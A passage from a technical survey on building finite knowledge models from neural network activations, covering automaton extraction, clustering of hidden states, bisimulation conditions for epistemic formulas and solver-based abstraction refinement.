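The opposite requirement, that the author never finds out, is mixed, and the automatic method does not work for it. If the abstract model wrongly makes the author seem ignorant, the formula comes out true, and the model checker returns no counterexample to show which states to split. Koleini and colleagues therefore ask the user to choose hidden variables from the author's local state and restore them. The tool repeats this until it finds a real leak or runs out of the author's variables to restore. This check took seven rounds and 148 seconds, instead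 of 6,577 seconds.

An agent can appear ignorant even when none of its own local states are merged, because hidden details elsewhere in the system can make impossible states seem reachable, as the two counters show. Restoring the author's whole local state therefore does not by itself prove that she is ignorant, and the method is more reliable for finding leaks than for ruling them out.

If a universal formula is true in an abstract model, it stays true after every further split, because each abstract model is an abstraction of the finer ones. Other formulas can switch between true and false as we split states. At the state that contains s2, for example, the formula about never forgetting p is true when 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are merged, false after we separate 0.5, and true again after we separate 0.1. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) studies the general principles behind such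 changes for branching-time formulas without knowledge operators.

In a three-valued model, refinement can start from the verdict "unknown" instead of from a counterexample. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, in *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, search for a state where a formula is unknown although its parts have definite verdicts at all relevant states. The cause is usually a transition, or a pair of abstract states that only the merge makes indistinguishable to the agent. To remove it, they compute an interpolant. Given two conditions that cannot both hold, an interpolant is a condition that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only terms that occur in both. Splitting a merged state by this condition separates the concrete states that caused the problem.

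The example is an auction in which each bid is 1 higher than the last and every bidder has a limited budget. The formula says that the bidders have common knowledge that the auction will end, and its truth is unknown in the first abstract model. For a bidder with a budget of 10, that model merges all bids from 1 to 9, so the price seems able to jump from 1 to 10. The interpolant "the next bid is at most 2" rules out the jump. Further rounds of refinement separate the remaining bids up to each bidder's budget. The formula then comes out true, but only after refinement has restored every value below the budgets that the merge had removed. For systems with infinitely many states, the procedure may never end.

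Splitting also leaves some verdicts unknown. Belardinelli and colleagues count K φ as false only where φ is false. The agent's activation is 0.5 at both s3 and s4, so even when 0.5 has its own cluster, K p remains unknown at s3 because the cluster cannot be split further.

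## Building a finite model from a network's activations

A modeler has to run a trained network, record its activations and build states from the recordings, because the network doesn't come with a small set of states to merge. Computer scientists have done this with recurrent networks since the early 1990s. The result is usually a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol, updates its state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

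### From recordings to an automaton

The usual procedure has five steps, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace through earlier work and follow themselves:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded vectors into clusters.
3. Draw an arrow from cluster A to cluster B, marked with a symbol, if that symbol ever took the network from a vector in A to a vector in B.
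4. Resolve conflicts, where the same cluster and symbol lead to several clusters.
5. Minimise the result by merging states that accept the same continuations.

For step 2, Wang and colleagues use k-means, which sorts the vectors into k clusters, a number the modeler chooses. It starts with k centres, often picked at random from the data. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both operations until no vector changes cluster. A new vector belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre.

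Some older methods divide the range of every unit into intervals instead. With a single cut at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0), and a network with 100 units has 2^100 possible cells. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, such exponential growth restricts automaton extraction from recurrent agents to small networks. With k-means, the number of clusters does not depend on the number of units.

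The conflicts in step 4 come from the clustering, since the network is deterministic. Two vectors in one cluster move to different clusters on the same symbol, so the cluster violates the back condition for transitions. In 1994 John Kolen argued that this is hard to avoid, because a recurrent network can drive nearby vectors apart exponentially fast. Wang and colleagues found experimentally that a large enough k mostly offset the effect of different starting vectors. Where conflicts remain, they keep only the most frequent arrow. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, keep all the conflicting arrows.

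Step 5 preserves which strings the automaton accepts. It amounts to partition refinement with "accept" as the only atom and transitions as the only relation. It is the wrong last step for a knowledge model because it doesn't take indistinguishability into account.

### How well extraction works on small networks

Many tests use the seven Tomita languages, which are simple sets of strings over two symbols. One contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and another contains all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. An automaton with three to six states recognises each language, so the extracted model can be compared with a known correct one.

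Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each language and extracted 13 automata from each network, one for each k from 3 to 15. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly. Of the 130 extractions per language, all succeeded for the language of strings made only of 1s, and half succeeded for the worst language. The average success rate was 75 percent. Many of the failures occurred because k was too small.

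Some of the automata did better than their networks. One network had learned to recognize strings without three 0s in a row. It classified all strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, but fewer than 1 percent of strings of 200 symbols. Its automaton got all the 200-symbol strings right. This improvement helps to recover the language, but it is a defect if the goal is to find out what the network knows, because the automaton leaves out the states the network gets into on long strings.

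Merrill and Tsilivis recovered all seven languages with a different method. They built a tree with one state for each prefix of the sampled strings, then merged two states if the network gave the same output at both and the hidden vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This method does not require choosing k, but the modeler still has to decide how similar the directions must be.

A correct automaton does not yet show that the clusters match its states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 59 languages and 1,350 recurrent networks, each at least 80 percent accurate. They ran every network alongside the true automaton and recorded the hidden vector and the automaton's state at each step. Then they clustered the vectors without using the states, and gave each cluster an ambiguity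 score:

−Σ f(q) log f(q), summed over the automaton's states q

Here f(q) is the share of the cluster's vectors that occurred in state q, and the base of the logarithm is n, the number of states. The score is 0 if all the vectors occurred in the same state, and 1 if they were spread evenly over all the states.

With k-means and k = 8n, every cluster scored 0 in 58 percent of the networks. The mean score, weighted by cluster size, was 0.018 and the worst was 0.67. A linear classifier trained on the true states separated them perfectly in 91 percent of the networks, so the vectors often encoded the state even where k-means did not recover it. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering alone is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

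Networks may also not represent all the automaton's states separately. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) examined about 500 networks, each trained on a different language, and found that hidden vectors corresponded better to small groups of states than to single states. The paper measured whether a decoder identifies the current state correctly and whether the decoded states also follow the automaton's transitions. A decoder can pass the first test and fail the second, much as clustering 0.1 with 0.2 preserves K p but not AX K p.

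No algorithm can confirm in general that an extraction is exact. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it is undecidable whether a weighted finite automaton and a recurrent language model give every string the same weight. Their result is for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, and it allows activations of unlimited precision. With unlimited precision, a network can simulate a Turing machine. With fixed precision, the number of states is finite but usually far too large to search.

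### Transformers and language-model agents

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes each token (a word or part of a word) together with the other tokens in its input, rather than carrying a single hidden state from step to step. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, describe their method as the first to extract automata from this architecture. They trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted an automaton from that network. The automaton agreed with the transformer on all test strings for four Tomita languages, on 97 percent for a fifth, and on about 76 percent for the other two, which the transformer itself had failed to learn. They point out that the automaton's transitions only simulate the transformer, which has no real transition for each new token.

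A transformer that writes out intermediate results comes closer to having a state. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model similar to GPT-2 to multiply elements of a 60-element group in sequence, writing down each partial product. In the late layers, two prompts activated almost the same neurons if they had the same partial product, and almost entirely different ones otherwise. But the model was trained on sequences of up to 20 elements, and its accuracy fell from 0.99 at length 20 to 0.53 at length 23 and 0 at length 30, so a finite model built from short runs would be wrong about long ones.

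The same experiments suggest that the written text is part of the agent's local state. Replacing the last partial product with a wrong one reduced the accuracy of the next step to 0.017.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested k-means on small transformers trained to predict the symbols emitted by a known random process. The process moves among four hidden states and emits one of six symbols in each. X clustered the activations with k = 4 and compared the transitions between clusters with the true transition probabilities. In the table, 0 would mean perfect agreement, and the rows differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state.

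| Symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| less clearly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest condition, a network with random weights did almost as well as a trained one, so the clusters there are no evidence that training produced anything like states. This matters less for K, which covers information regardless of its source. A more serious problem for a knowledge model is that recovering the transitions does not mean recovering the hidden state. Each hidden state in this process can follow itself and can emit every symbol, so all four remain possible after any sequence. A predictor that sees only the symbols therefore cannot determine which state the process is in, however good its clusters look.

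According to X, the results do not support any state-machine claim about frontier language models. Recent work on agents built on such models uses logs of actions instead of activations. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) extracts automata from 12 datasets of agents that fix software, browse the web or serve customers. Apart from the initial state, each state stands for the kind of action or message that came last, so 7 to 43 states are enough. On average, the automata could replay at least 99.7 percent of a held-out log.

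A single automaton also replayed the logs of four language models without a failure. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and prompts shape the pattern of actions more than the language model does. If so, such an automaton is of little use for finding out what a particular model knows.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) includes the environment's responses in its finite model. A language model sorts actions and responses into categories, and a learning algorithm then builds a Markov chain, merging states if their continuations look statistically alike. Each state is labeled with a category of action and a category of response. But the response is only what the agent saw, and K depends on the state the environment was actually in.

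Extraction therefore works best for small recurrent networks with a simple, known task. For transformers, the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks. The finite models of deployed agents summarise the agents' actions. These studies measure how well the finite model matches outputs or logs, and a few compare clusters with a known process, but none evaluates a knowledge formula.

### What a knowledge model needs in addition

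To build a knowledge model, we have to record the environment's state x with the activations h at every step, because whether the agent knows p depends on which environment states p is true in. Muškardin and colleagues recorded such pairs but used them only for scoring. If formulas mention several agents, we also have to record all their activations at the same moment.

The possibility set of a local state is the set of descriptions of the rest of the system that are reachable together with it. With one agent, these descriptions are environment states. If p is a fact about the environment, the agent knows p exactly when p is true in every member of the possibility set. In the six-state example, activation 0.1 has the possibility set {p}, activation 0.5 has {p, ¬p}, and activation 0.9 has {¬p}.

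Verdicts about knowledge are reliable only if each activation's possibility set is complete. A missing element can make the agent seem to know a fact about the environment that it doesn't know. Clustering combines the possibility sets of several activations, which can hide knowledge the agent has. A model built from samples and then clustered can contain both errors.

One could compute the reachable pairs instead of sampling them. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, but it requires full knowledge of a deterministic environment and becomes intractable as runs get longer, so for most networks the pairs still have to be sampled.

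### How shortcuts create false knowledge

Suppose the log of the six-state system contains no run that starts at s4, so it never records activation 0.5 with p false. In the resulting model, the agent knows p at s3, and both AG K p and the formula about never forgetting p are true at s1. All three results are wrong for the actual system, and the error can't be detected from the log.

Gaps like this are common even in large logs. If a state has probability 0.001 of appearing in each independent sample, the probability that 3,000 samples miss it is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Successive steps of one run are not independent samples, so if one run in a thousand starts at s4, 3,000 runs of 100 steps each still miss s4 about 5 percent of the time, even though they produce 300,000 recorded activations.

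A system with many rare events needs a larger log. Cho and colleagues prove that if each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least q, then (1/q) ln(r/δ) independent runs include all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 51 transitions, q = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 6,900 runs. The same calculation works for pairings of environment states and activations. But the modeler has to assume a value for q, and cannot tell from the log how rare the missing events are.

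Cho and colleagues also delete a transition that occurs only once in the log, unless its state has no other transition. This makes sense for an automaton that predicts an agent's next action. In a knowledge model, a rule like this could delete the only evidence that the agent doesn't know something. A state with probability 0.001 has about a 20 percent chance of appearing at most once in 3,000 samples.

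Keeping only the most frequent transition is just as risky. If we cluster 0.1 with 0.2, the merged state inherits a self-loop from s2 and an arrow to s3 from s1. A ten-step run from s2 adds ten to the self-loop's count, while a run from s1 adds only one to the count for the arrow to s3. So even if both starting points are equally common, the majority rule deletes the arrow to s3. AG K p is then true at the merged state, which wrongly suggests that it holds at s1, where the agent stops knowing p one step later.

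Keeping both arrows avoids this error, because a universal formula that is true in a model that keeps all of the network's behaviour is also true of the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same idea for strings. To verify that a network accepts only permitted strings, it is enough to check an automaton that accepts every string the network accepts and possibly others.

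Majority labels cause a similar error. Suppose p is true in 999 of 1,000 recorded visits to activation 0.5. If we label the cluster "p" and dismiss the remaining visit as noise, the agent counts as knowing p at s4, where p is false, which contradicts the definition of knowledge.

A low ambiguity score does not rule out the error. With two possible states, a cluster in which one of 1,000 vectors comes from a different state than the rest scores about 0.011, which is below the mean that Muškardin and colleagues report for k = 8n. To avoid the error, we have to keep a separate global state for every recorded pairing of an environment state with a cluster, however rare.

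### Activations that occur only once

If every recorded vector occurs only once, each possibility set in the log has a single element, so the agent seems to know everything.

This includes facts that it has no way of knowing. Suppose the environment's state includes the result of a coin toss in another room that never affects what the agent observes. If a vector occurs only once, in a run where the coin landed heads, the agent seems to know the result. Another run with the same observations but tails would produce the same vector and correct the mistake. But long sequences of observations rarely repeat. With two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million sequences of length 20.

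This problem is severe for an agent built on a language model if the agent keeps its whole text in context. By Moses's rule of thumb, all of that text belongs in the local state. The text grows with every step, so no local state occurs twice in a run, and few are likely to occur in two different runs.

Clustering helps only if the clusters are large enough to group vectors from different runs. Muškardin and colleagues also tried mean shift, which finds regions where vectors are dense and doesn't need k in advance. With its narrowest setting, every cluster scored 0 in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, a better result than that of the linear classifier trained on the true states. But it produced up to 1,500 clusters from roughly 2,500 vectors. A cluster with one vector always scores 0, and Muškardin and colleagues accept that this weakens their result.

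X fixes the clusters using one part of the data and evaluates them on sequences not used for clustering. The same check can reveal incomplete possibility sets in a knowledge model. A cluster's possibility set was incomplete if the cluster keeps occurring in the new runs with environment states it had not occurred with before.

### Clusters as an approximation or as a definition

How fine the clusters should be depends on what they represent. They can approximate a finer local state, such as the exact activations, which determines what the agent knows. Or the modeler can define the agent's local state as its cluster, so that differences within a cluster don't count as information the agent has. The same answer about what the agent knows can be wrong under one reading and right under the other, as the table shows for the clustering of 0.2 with 0.5.

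| | Clusters approximate the activations | Clusters define the local state |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent know p at s2? | yes, because 0.2 occurs only with p | no, because the cluster also occurs with ¬p |
| K p comes out false at s2 | wrong | right |
| Merging s2 with s3 | changes the verdict on K p at s2 | changes no verdict |

If clusters approximate the activations, preservation means that formulas have the same truth values in the clustered model as in the model with the finer local states. The clustering can then violate the bisimulation conditions, as this one does.

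If clusters define the local state, the agent has no finer knowledge to preserve. The exact activation still helps determine what happens next, so it stays in the global state, as if it were a part of the environment that the agent cannot see. Preservation matters only when we merge global states to make this model smaller. The agent now cannot tell s2, s3 and s4 apart. States s2 and s3 are now bisimilar, because p is true at both and each leads only to itself. We can therefore merge them without changing the truth value of any formula.

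Redefining the local state still leaves some merges unsafe. If 0.1 and 0.2 form a cluster, s1 and s2 still differ on AX K p, so merging them changes the formula's truth value at one of them under either definition of the local state.

Using clusters to define what the agent knows is reasonable if something in the system receives only the cluster, such as a monitor that reads only cluster labels. X also mentions networks that Tamkin and colleagues trained with a discrete codebook, so that the features are discrete from the start. Without such a reason, the definition is arbitrary, because another value of k or another random start for k-means can change what the agent knows even though the network is the same.

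We can treat clusters as an approximation only if there is a finer local state that is itself informative, and exact activations may be too fine to be informative. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest a candidate for networks whose units have values between −1 and 1. Training tends to push these values towards the extremes, so we can round each one to −1 or 1 and use the resulting pattern as the local state.

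They also prove a condition under which two vectors must have the same pattern. In a network with d units, two different patterns, scaled to length 1, are at least 2/√d apart. So if two recorded vectors, also scaled to length 1, are each within ε of their scaled patterns and less than 2/√d − 2ε apart, they must have the same pattern. If every pair of vectors in a cluster meets these conditions, clustering them loses no information about their patterns.

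Ordinary k-means does not guarantee that its clusters satisfy the bisimulation conditions. Those conditions depend on which environment states the vectors occur with and which clusters they lead to, but k-means groups vectors by distance alone.

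## Forcing activation clusters to satisfy the bisimulation conditions

A clustering of activations preserves every formula if all activations in a cluster have the same possibility set and states that merge have matching successors. These conditions are derived from the definition of bisimulation, not taken from a published theorem.

### Two tests for a clustering

We consider a single agent whose activations h include its current input. A global state is then a pair (x, h), where x is the state of the environment. All atoms are facts about the environment. We sort the activations into clusters and label each environment state, giving two environment states the same label only if the same atoms are true at both. Merging turns (x, h) into (label of x, cluster of h). The possibility set P(h) contains every label that occurs with h at some reachable state.

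- Knowledge test: any two activations in the same cluster have the same possibility set.
- Transition test: any two reachable states with the same label and the same cluster lead to the same merged states.

If a clustering passes both tests, the relation that links each state to its merged state is a bisimulation. The atoms condition holds because of the restriction on labels, and the forth condition holds for every merge of this kind. To check the back condition for knowledge, take a reachable state (x, h) and any merged state with the same cluster and some label e. Then e occurs with some activation in the cluster, so by the knowledge test it also occurs with h. This means there is a reachable state (y, h) where y has label e, and the agent cannot tell this state from (x, h). The transition test restates the back condition for transitions.

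The knowledge test is also necessary if the labels list only which atoms are true. Suppose h and h′ share a cluster, and label e occurs with h′ but never with h. Let φ be the conjunction that describes e atom by atom. The agent knows ¬φ wherever its activation is h, but it doesn't know ¬φ in the merged model, because the cluster also occurs with e. So clusters preserve K only if all activations in a cluster have the same possibility set.

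Such labels may be too coarse for formulas about time, because two environment states can agree on p now and differ on it one step later. If a single activation occurs with both states, splitting clusters will not help, and the modeler has to refine the labels. Labels can also be too fine. If they record a coin toss in another room that never affects anything else, the knowledge test may reject a harmless merge. In a finite model, a failed test therefore means that either the merge changes the truth value of some formula or the merged model still keeps some bisimilar states separate.

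With several agents, the possibility set of one agent's activation has to list the other agents' clusters as well as the label, because whether a knows that b knows p depends on which cluster b is in. Reclustering b's activations therefore changes a's possibility sets, so we have to repeat the tests for every agent.

If we can list the reachable states of a single-agent system, we can use the tests to group its activations. We first group them by possibility set. We then split any group in which two activations occur with the same label but lead to different merged states, and repeat until no group splits. This is partition refinement, except that it only splits the agent's local states. In the six-state example, the initial groups are {0.1, 0.2}, {0.5} and {0.9, 1.0}. The first group splits because 0.1 leads to 0.5 while 0.2 leads to itself.

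Few vectors in a log of real-valued activations occur twice, so one can first group them into many small cells, such as the sign patterns that Merrill and Tsilivis suggest, and then merge cells that pass the tests. A log may miss rare pairings, so two cells with the same recorded possibility set may still differ in the actual system.

### What k-means merges

K-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their cluster centres. For a cluster of two points, this sum is half the squared distance between them. With five activations and four clusters, exactly one pair merges, so we can compare the possible merges by this sum.

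In the six-state example, merging the activations 0.9 and 1.0 gives a bisimulation, while merging 0.1 and 0.2 does not. Both merges add 0.005 to the k-means objective, so k-means on the activations alone cannot distinguish them.

A simple improvement is to pair each activation with the next one and cluster the pairs. Activation 0.1 becomes the point (0.1, 0.5), and 0.2 becomes (0.2, 0.2), which moves them further apart. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues do this for systems without agents in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025).

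| Merge | Same possibility set | Matching successors | Cost on activations | Cost on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.0 | yes | yes | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | yes | no | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | no | yes | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | no | yes | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The paired method picks the right merge here partly by luck, because matching the dynamics does not guarantee that a merge meets the condition on knowledge. The activation that occurs with both p and ¬p happens to be far from the others. Suppose the network used 0.21 for it instead of 0.5, with everything else unchanged. The closest activations would then be 0.2 and 0.21, with a squared distance of 0.0001. Both lead to themselves, so merging them passes the transition test. But 0.2 occurs only with p, while 0.21 occurs with both p and ¬p, so the agent knows p at s2 before the merge but not after it.

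We could encode the possibility sets as two extra coordinates in the points that k-means clusters. One is 1 if p is possible, and the other is 1 if ¬p is possible. The table shows the costs with 0.21 in place of 0.5.

| Merge | Pairs only | With possibility sets | With possibility sets now and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.21 | 0.0001 | 0.5001 | 1.0001 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.5051 |
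| 0.1 and 0.21 | 0.0061 | 0.5061 | 0.5061 |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding only the current possibility sets to the points stops the clustering from merging 0.2 with 0.21, but it then merges 0.1 with 0.2, which is also wrong. The next activations of 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.21 and 0.2, which are numerically close even though the agent knows p at only one of them. The clustering makes the right merge once the points also include the possibility sets of the next activations.

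This still covers only one step, and differences between activations may appear only after many steps. It also doesn't determine k. With three clusters, every clustering of the five activations fails at least one test, but k-means still returns one. Ruling out bad merges requires a separate check of the result.

### Clustering with a solver as the check

Coppola and colleagues combine clustering with such a check. Their systems have a continuous state x and a known rule f that gives the next state f(x), but no agents or knowledge operators. The finite model consists of k anchor points, and each state belongs to the cell of its nearest anchor. Each anchor a transitions to the anchor of the cell that contains f(a).

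The aim is an approximate bisimulation, a relation between states and anchors with three properties:

- It relates every state to at least one anchor.
- If it relates x to an anchor, it relates f(x) to that anchor's successor.
- It relates a state to an anchor only if their distance is within a tolerance ε.

Every state and every anchor has exactly one successor, so the second property covers both forth and back. In the version that Coppola and colleagues study, called multi-resolution, the tolerance may vary from place to place. The search for anchors and a relation goes as follows:

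1. Sample some states, compute their successors, and run k-means on the pairs (x, f(x)). The first half of each cluster centre becomes an anchor. Extra weight on some samples can place more anchors where the tolerance is small.
2. Enlarge each cell around its anchor by a factor of at least 1, and relate the anchor to every state in the enlarged cell. A solver looks for factors that satisfy the second and third properties on all the samples.
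3. Ask a solver whether any state in the whole domain violates these properties. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.
4. If no factors work in step 2, split the cell where the search failed, along with all cells that lead into it, and try again.

The cells need to be enlarged because f may send part of a cell into its successor and part into a neighbour. Relating some states to more than one anchor accounts for the overlap, if the tolerance allows it.

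Only step 3 gives a guarantee. K-means supplies a first guess, and a bad one makes the procedure slower or adds states but cannot make the final result wrong. The solver's answer holds for infinitely many states, including those far from every sample.

The tolerance determines the number of states. For example, suppose each step doubles x, x ranges from 1 to 16, and the tolerance is 1. Between 8 and 16, we need four intervals of length 2, each with its anchor in the middle. Errors also double at each step, so the intervals one step earlier must be half as long. This gives four intervals between 4 and 8, four between 2 and 4, and four between 1 and 2, for a total of 16 states, the minimum for this tolerance.

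Now suppose the tolerance grows linearly from 0.5 at x = 1 to 3 at x = 13. A model with a uniform tolerance would have to use 0.5 everywhere, which takes 32 states. With a variable tolerance, two intervals cover 8 to 16, split at 10. Repeatedly halving their endpoints gives the intervals for smaller x and brings the total to 8 states. If x has no upper limit, no uniform tolerance works, however large, but a tolerance of one third of the anchor's value works with infinitely many anchors.

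### When a finite model exists

Earlier existence results covered systems whose trajectories converge towards one another. Coppola and colleagues prove existence under a weaker condition: two trajectories that start close together must stay close. More exactly, their distance at every later time is at most α(d), where d is their distance at the start and α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A finite model then exists for every choice of tolerances if, in addition, the domain is closed and bounded and one of these holds:

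- The system has a stable equilibrium, and every trajectory from the domain converges to it.
- Every trajectory leaves the domain within some fixed number of steps.

For a neural agent, x would have to be the whole global state, environment and activations together, and the environment would have to be deterministic. Even then, many agents would not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The condition on distances implies that f is continuous, but a tiny change in activations can switch an agent between braking and accelerating. Recurrent networks can also separate nearby vectors exponentially fast, as Kolen argued.

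Requiring a single equilibrium is even more restrictive, since it means that the system ends up in the same state wherever it starts. An agent that has to remember one bit forever cannot satisfy this requirement. The six-state example also fails it, because five of its states lead only to themselves. However, the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and the procedure may find a valid model for a system that doesn't meet it. For example, the doubling system on an unlimited range doesn't meet the condition but has a valid, though infinite, model.

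### Benchmarks and solver limits

The test systems all have two variables. For a linear system that rotates and shrinks its state, the procedure found a valid model with 30 states in about 6 seconds. For another linear system, it needed 171 states, compared with 400 for an earlier method's uniform grid, and achieved a finer worst-case tolerance. A nonlinear system whose trajectories do not always converge towards one another took 118 seconds with 400 states. When the procedure started from 300 states instead, the first attempt failed, but splitting some cells produced a valid model with 358 states, and the two rounds took 90 seconds in total.

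An older method by Tazaki and colleagues produces smaller models. The following comparison uses the rotating system with three uniform tolerances.

| Tolerance | States, Coppola and colleagues | Time | States, older method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 152 | 9.6 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| 0.2 | 203 | 8.6 s | 124 | 10.0 s |
| 0.1 | 1,431 | 93.4 s | 491 | 148.2 s |

Step 3 takes most of the running time. If f is a polynomial, the solver Z3 usually finishes quickly for fewer than six to eight variables and degrees below four, but it may never finish on harder problems. Coppola and colleagues report that this step scales poorly with the number of variables. A network with 100 activations is far beyond that range, and networks with tanh units are not polynomial. The method might work on activations compressed to a few coordinates, but then f would have to describe how those coordinates evolve,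 which the network's weights do not directly provide.

### What a constraint on possibility sets would require

The knowledge test is a natural fourth property to add, but reachability is the main difficulty. For simplicity, Coppola and colleagues treat every state in the domain as a possible initial state. If we did this with a neural agent and let every activation occur with every environment state, all activations would have the same possibility set. Any clustering would then pass the test, but the agent would know only facts that are true everywhere. So the solver needs a description of which pairs (x, h) the system can reach.

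The counterexamples also change form. To show that a clustering fails the transition property, the solver exhibits one state, and anyone can confirm the failure by computing its successor. To show that it fails the knowledge test, one needs two activations h and h′ in the same cluster and a label that occurs with h′ but not with h. A single run can show that the label occurs with h′, but showing that it never occurs with h requires ruling it out in all runs.

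One could bound the possibility sets from below with recorded runs, which show labels that occur with a given activation h. One could bound them from above with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all initial states and that the system cannot leave. The invariant gives every label that might occur anywhere in the cluster. If the recorded labels for each activation in the cluster include all of these, the possibility sets are equal and the cluster passes. Recorded runs cannot cover a cluster with infinitely many activations, so we would need a general rule that constructs a suitable run for each activation and label.

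The invariant alone is enough to prove knowledge. If p is true at every state of the invariant whose activation lies in the cluster, the agent knows p at every reachable state with such an activation. The runs are needed to show that the merge hasn't hidden any knowledge.

### Learning exact classes as decision trees

*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop of learner and verifier to find an exact bisimulation. The systems may be nondeterministic and have infinitely many states, as long as no state has more than k successors, for some fixed k.

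A decision tree sorts the states into classes. Its top nodes test the atoms, so that states in the same class agree on them, and the nodes below test linear inequalities between the variables. A solver chooses the coefficients to fit a sample of state pairs. A second solver call then looks for two states in the same class that violate the bisimulation conditions. Any such pair it finds joins the sample. If no coefficients fit the sample, the tree gets another layer.

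The result is a stuttering bisimulation, as in partial-order reduction, so it preserves only formulas without next-step operators. The learner must also find a ranking function, whose whole-number value decreases during repeated steps within a class, which guarantees that these steps end.

In one example, a program holds two integers x and y and, while x is positive, subtracts one from the other, sometimes at random. A decision tree that tests x ≤ 0 and 2x − y ≤ 0 sorts the program's infinitely many states into three classes. One class contains exactly the states from which the program may either stop or run forever.

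The method is fast on large systems with a simple structure. On four clock synchronisation models with 2.5 × 10^8 states each, it took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds on average. A model checker based on binary decision diagrams took 57 to 161 seconds to check one safety formula on the same models, and it exceeded the 500-second limit when checking that the clocks keep synchronising. But the search may fail, since some infinite systems have no finite quotient of this kind. Model checking for such systems is undecidable in general.

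Two features that the method relies on make it hard to add knowledge. The back condition requires that some successor match. A program with at most k successors supplies k functions that compute them, so the solver can replace "some successor" with a list of k cases. It cannot do the same for K, because no function in the program computes the states that an agent confuses with the present one. Abate and colleagues also compare all states at once, regardless of where the system starts. This gives more general results about time, but for K, as noted above, counting unreachable states can make the agent appear not to know something it does know.

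Both methods certify the transition test, one with a tolerance and one exactly. Neither group tried its method on a neural network.

### Training on samples instead

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, bisimulation has a numerical version that scales to networks. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the distance between taking action a in state s and taking action a′ in state s′ as

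|r(s, a) − r(s′, a′)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. The discount factor γ < 1 makes later differences count less. W measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If W uses the resulting distances between states, two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar with respect to rewards and transitions.

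*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) lists several methods that train an encoder network with a loss inspired by bisimulation, including DeepMDP and deep bisimulation metrics. These methods can handle high-dimensional observations such as images, which the solver-based methods cannot. But the average loss on samples can be low even if the encoder seriously violates the bisimulation conditions at a rare state, so a low loss does not prove that the conditions hold.

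Even a loss of zero would not guarantee that the codes preserve knowledge formulas. If the reward in the six-state example is 1 when p is true and 0 otherwise, states s2 and s3 have the same reward. Each leads only to itself, so the distance between them is zero. The loss therefore does not keep their codes apart, even though the agent knows p at one and not at the other.

Rosas does prove a guarantee, but it is about rewards. Let the value of a state be the total discounted reward that the best policy can obtain from it. If we compute values in a smaller model, the error in the original model is at most

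(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the computation in the smaller model is from finished, and the abstraction error comes from distances like the one above. Rosas refines the smaller model as soon as the learning error in the bound falls to the level of the abstraction error. An agent can lose knowledge without affecting this bound if that knowledge makes no difference to the rewards the agent can obtain.

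The closest approach to a condition on possibility sets comes from control theory. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) describes how to train a recurrent encoder to predict the set of observations that could come next, given its hidden state and an action. The training target is the set of all observations that followed the same history and action in the data, and the loss measures the distance between the predicted set and this target. One option is an average Hausdorff distance, which compares each element of either set with the nearest element of the other.

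As with K, only possibility matters, not probability. Giving two histories the same hidden state increases the loss if they allow different next observations, so training favours separating them. But the sets of possible next observations concern the future, whereas the knowledge test concerns what is true now, including facts the agent may never observe. The sets also come from data, and nothing verifies the trained network on histories outside that data.

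### Learning which states an agent confuses

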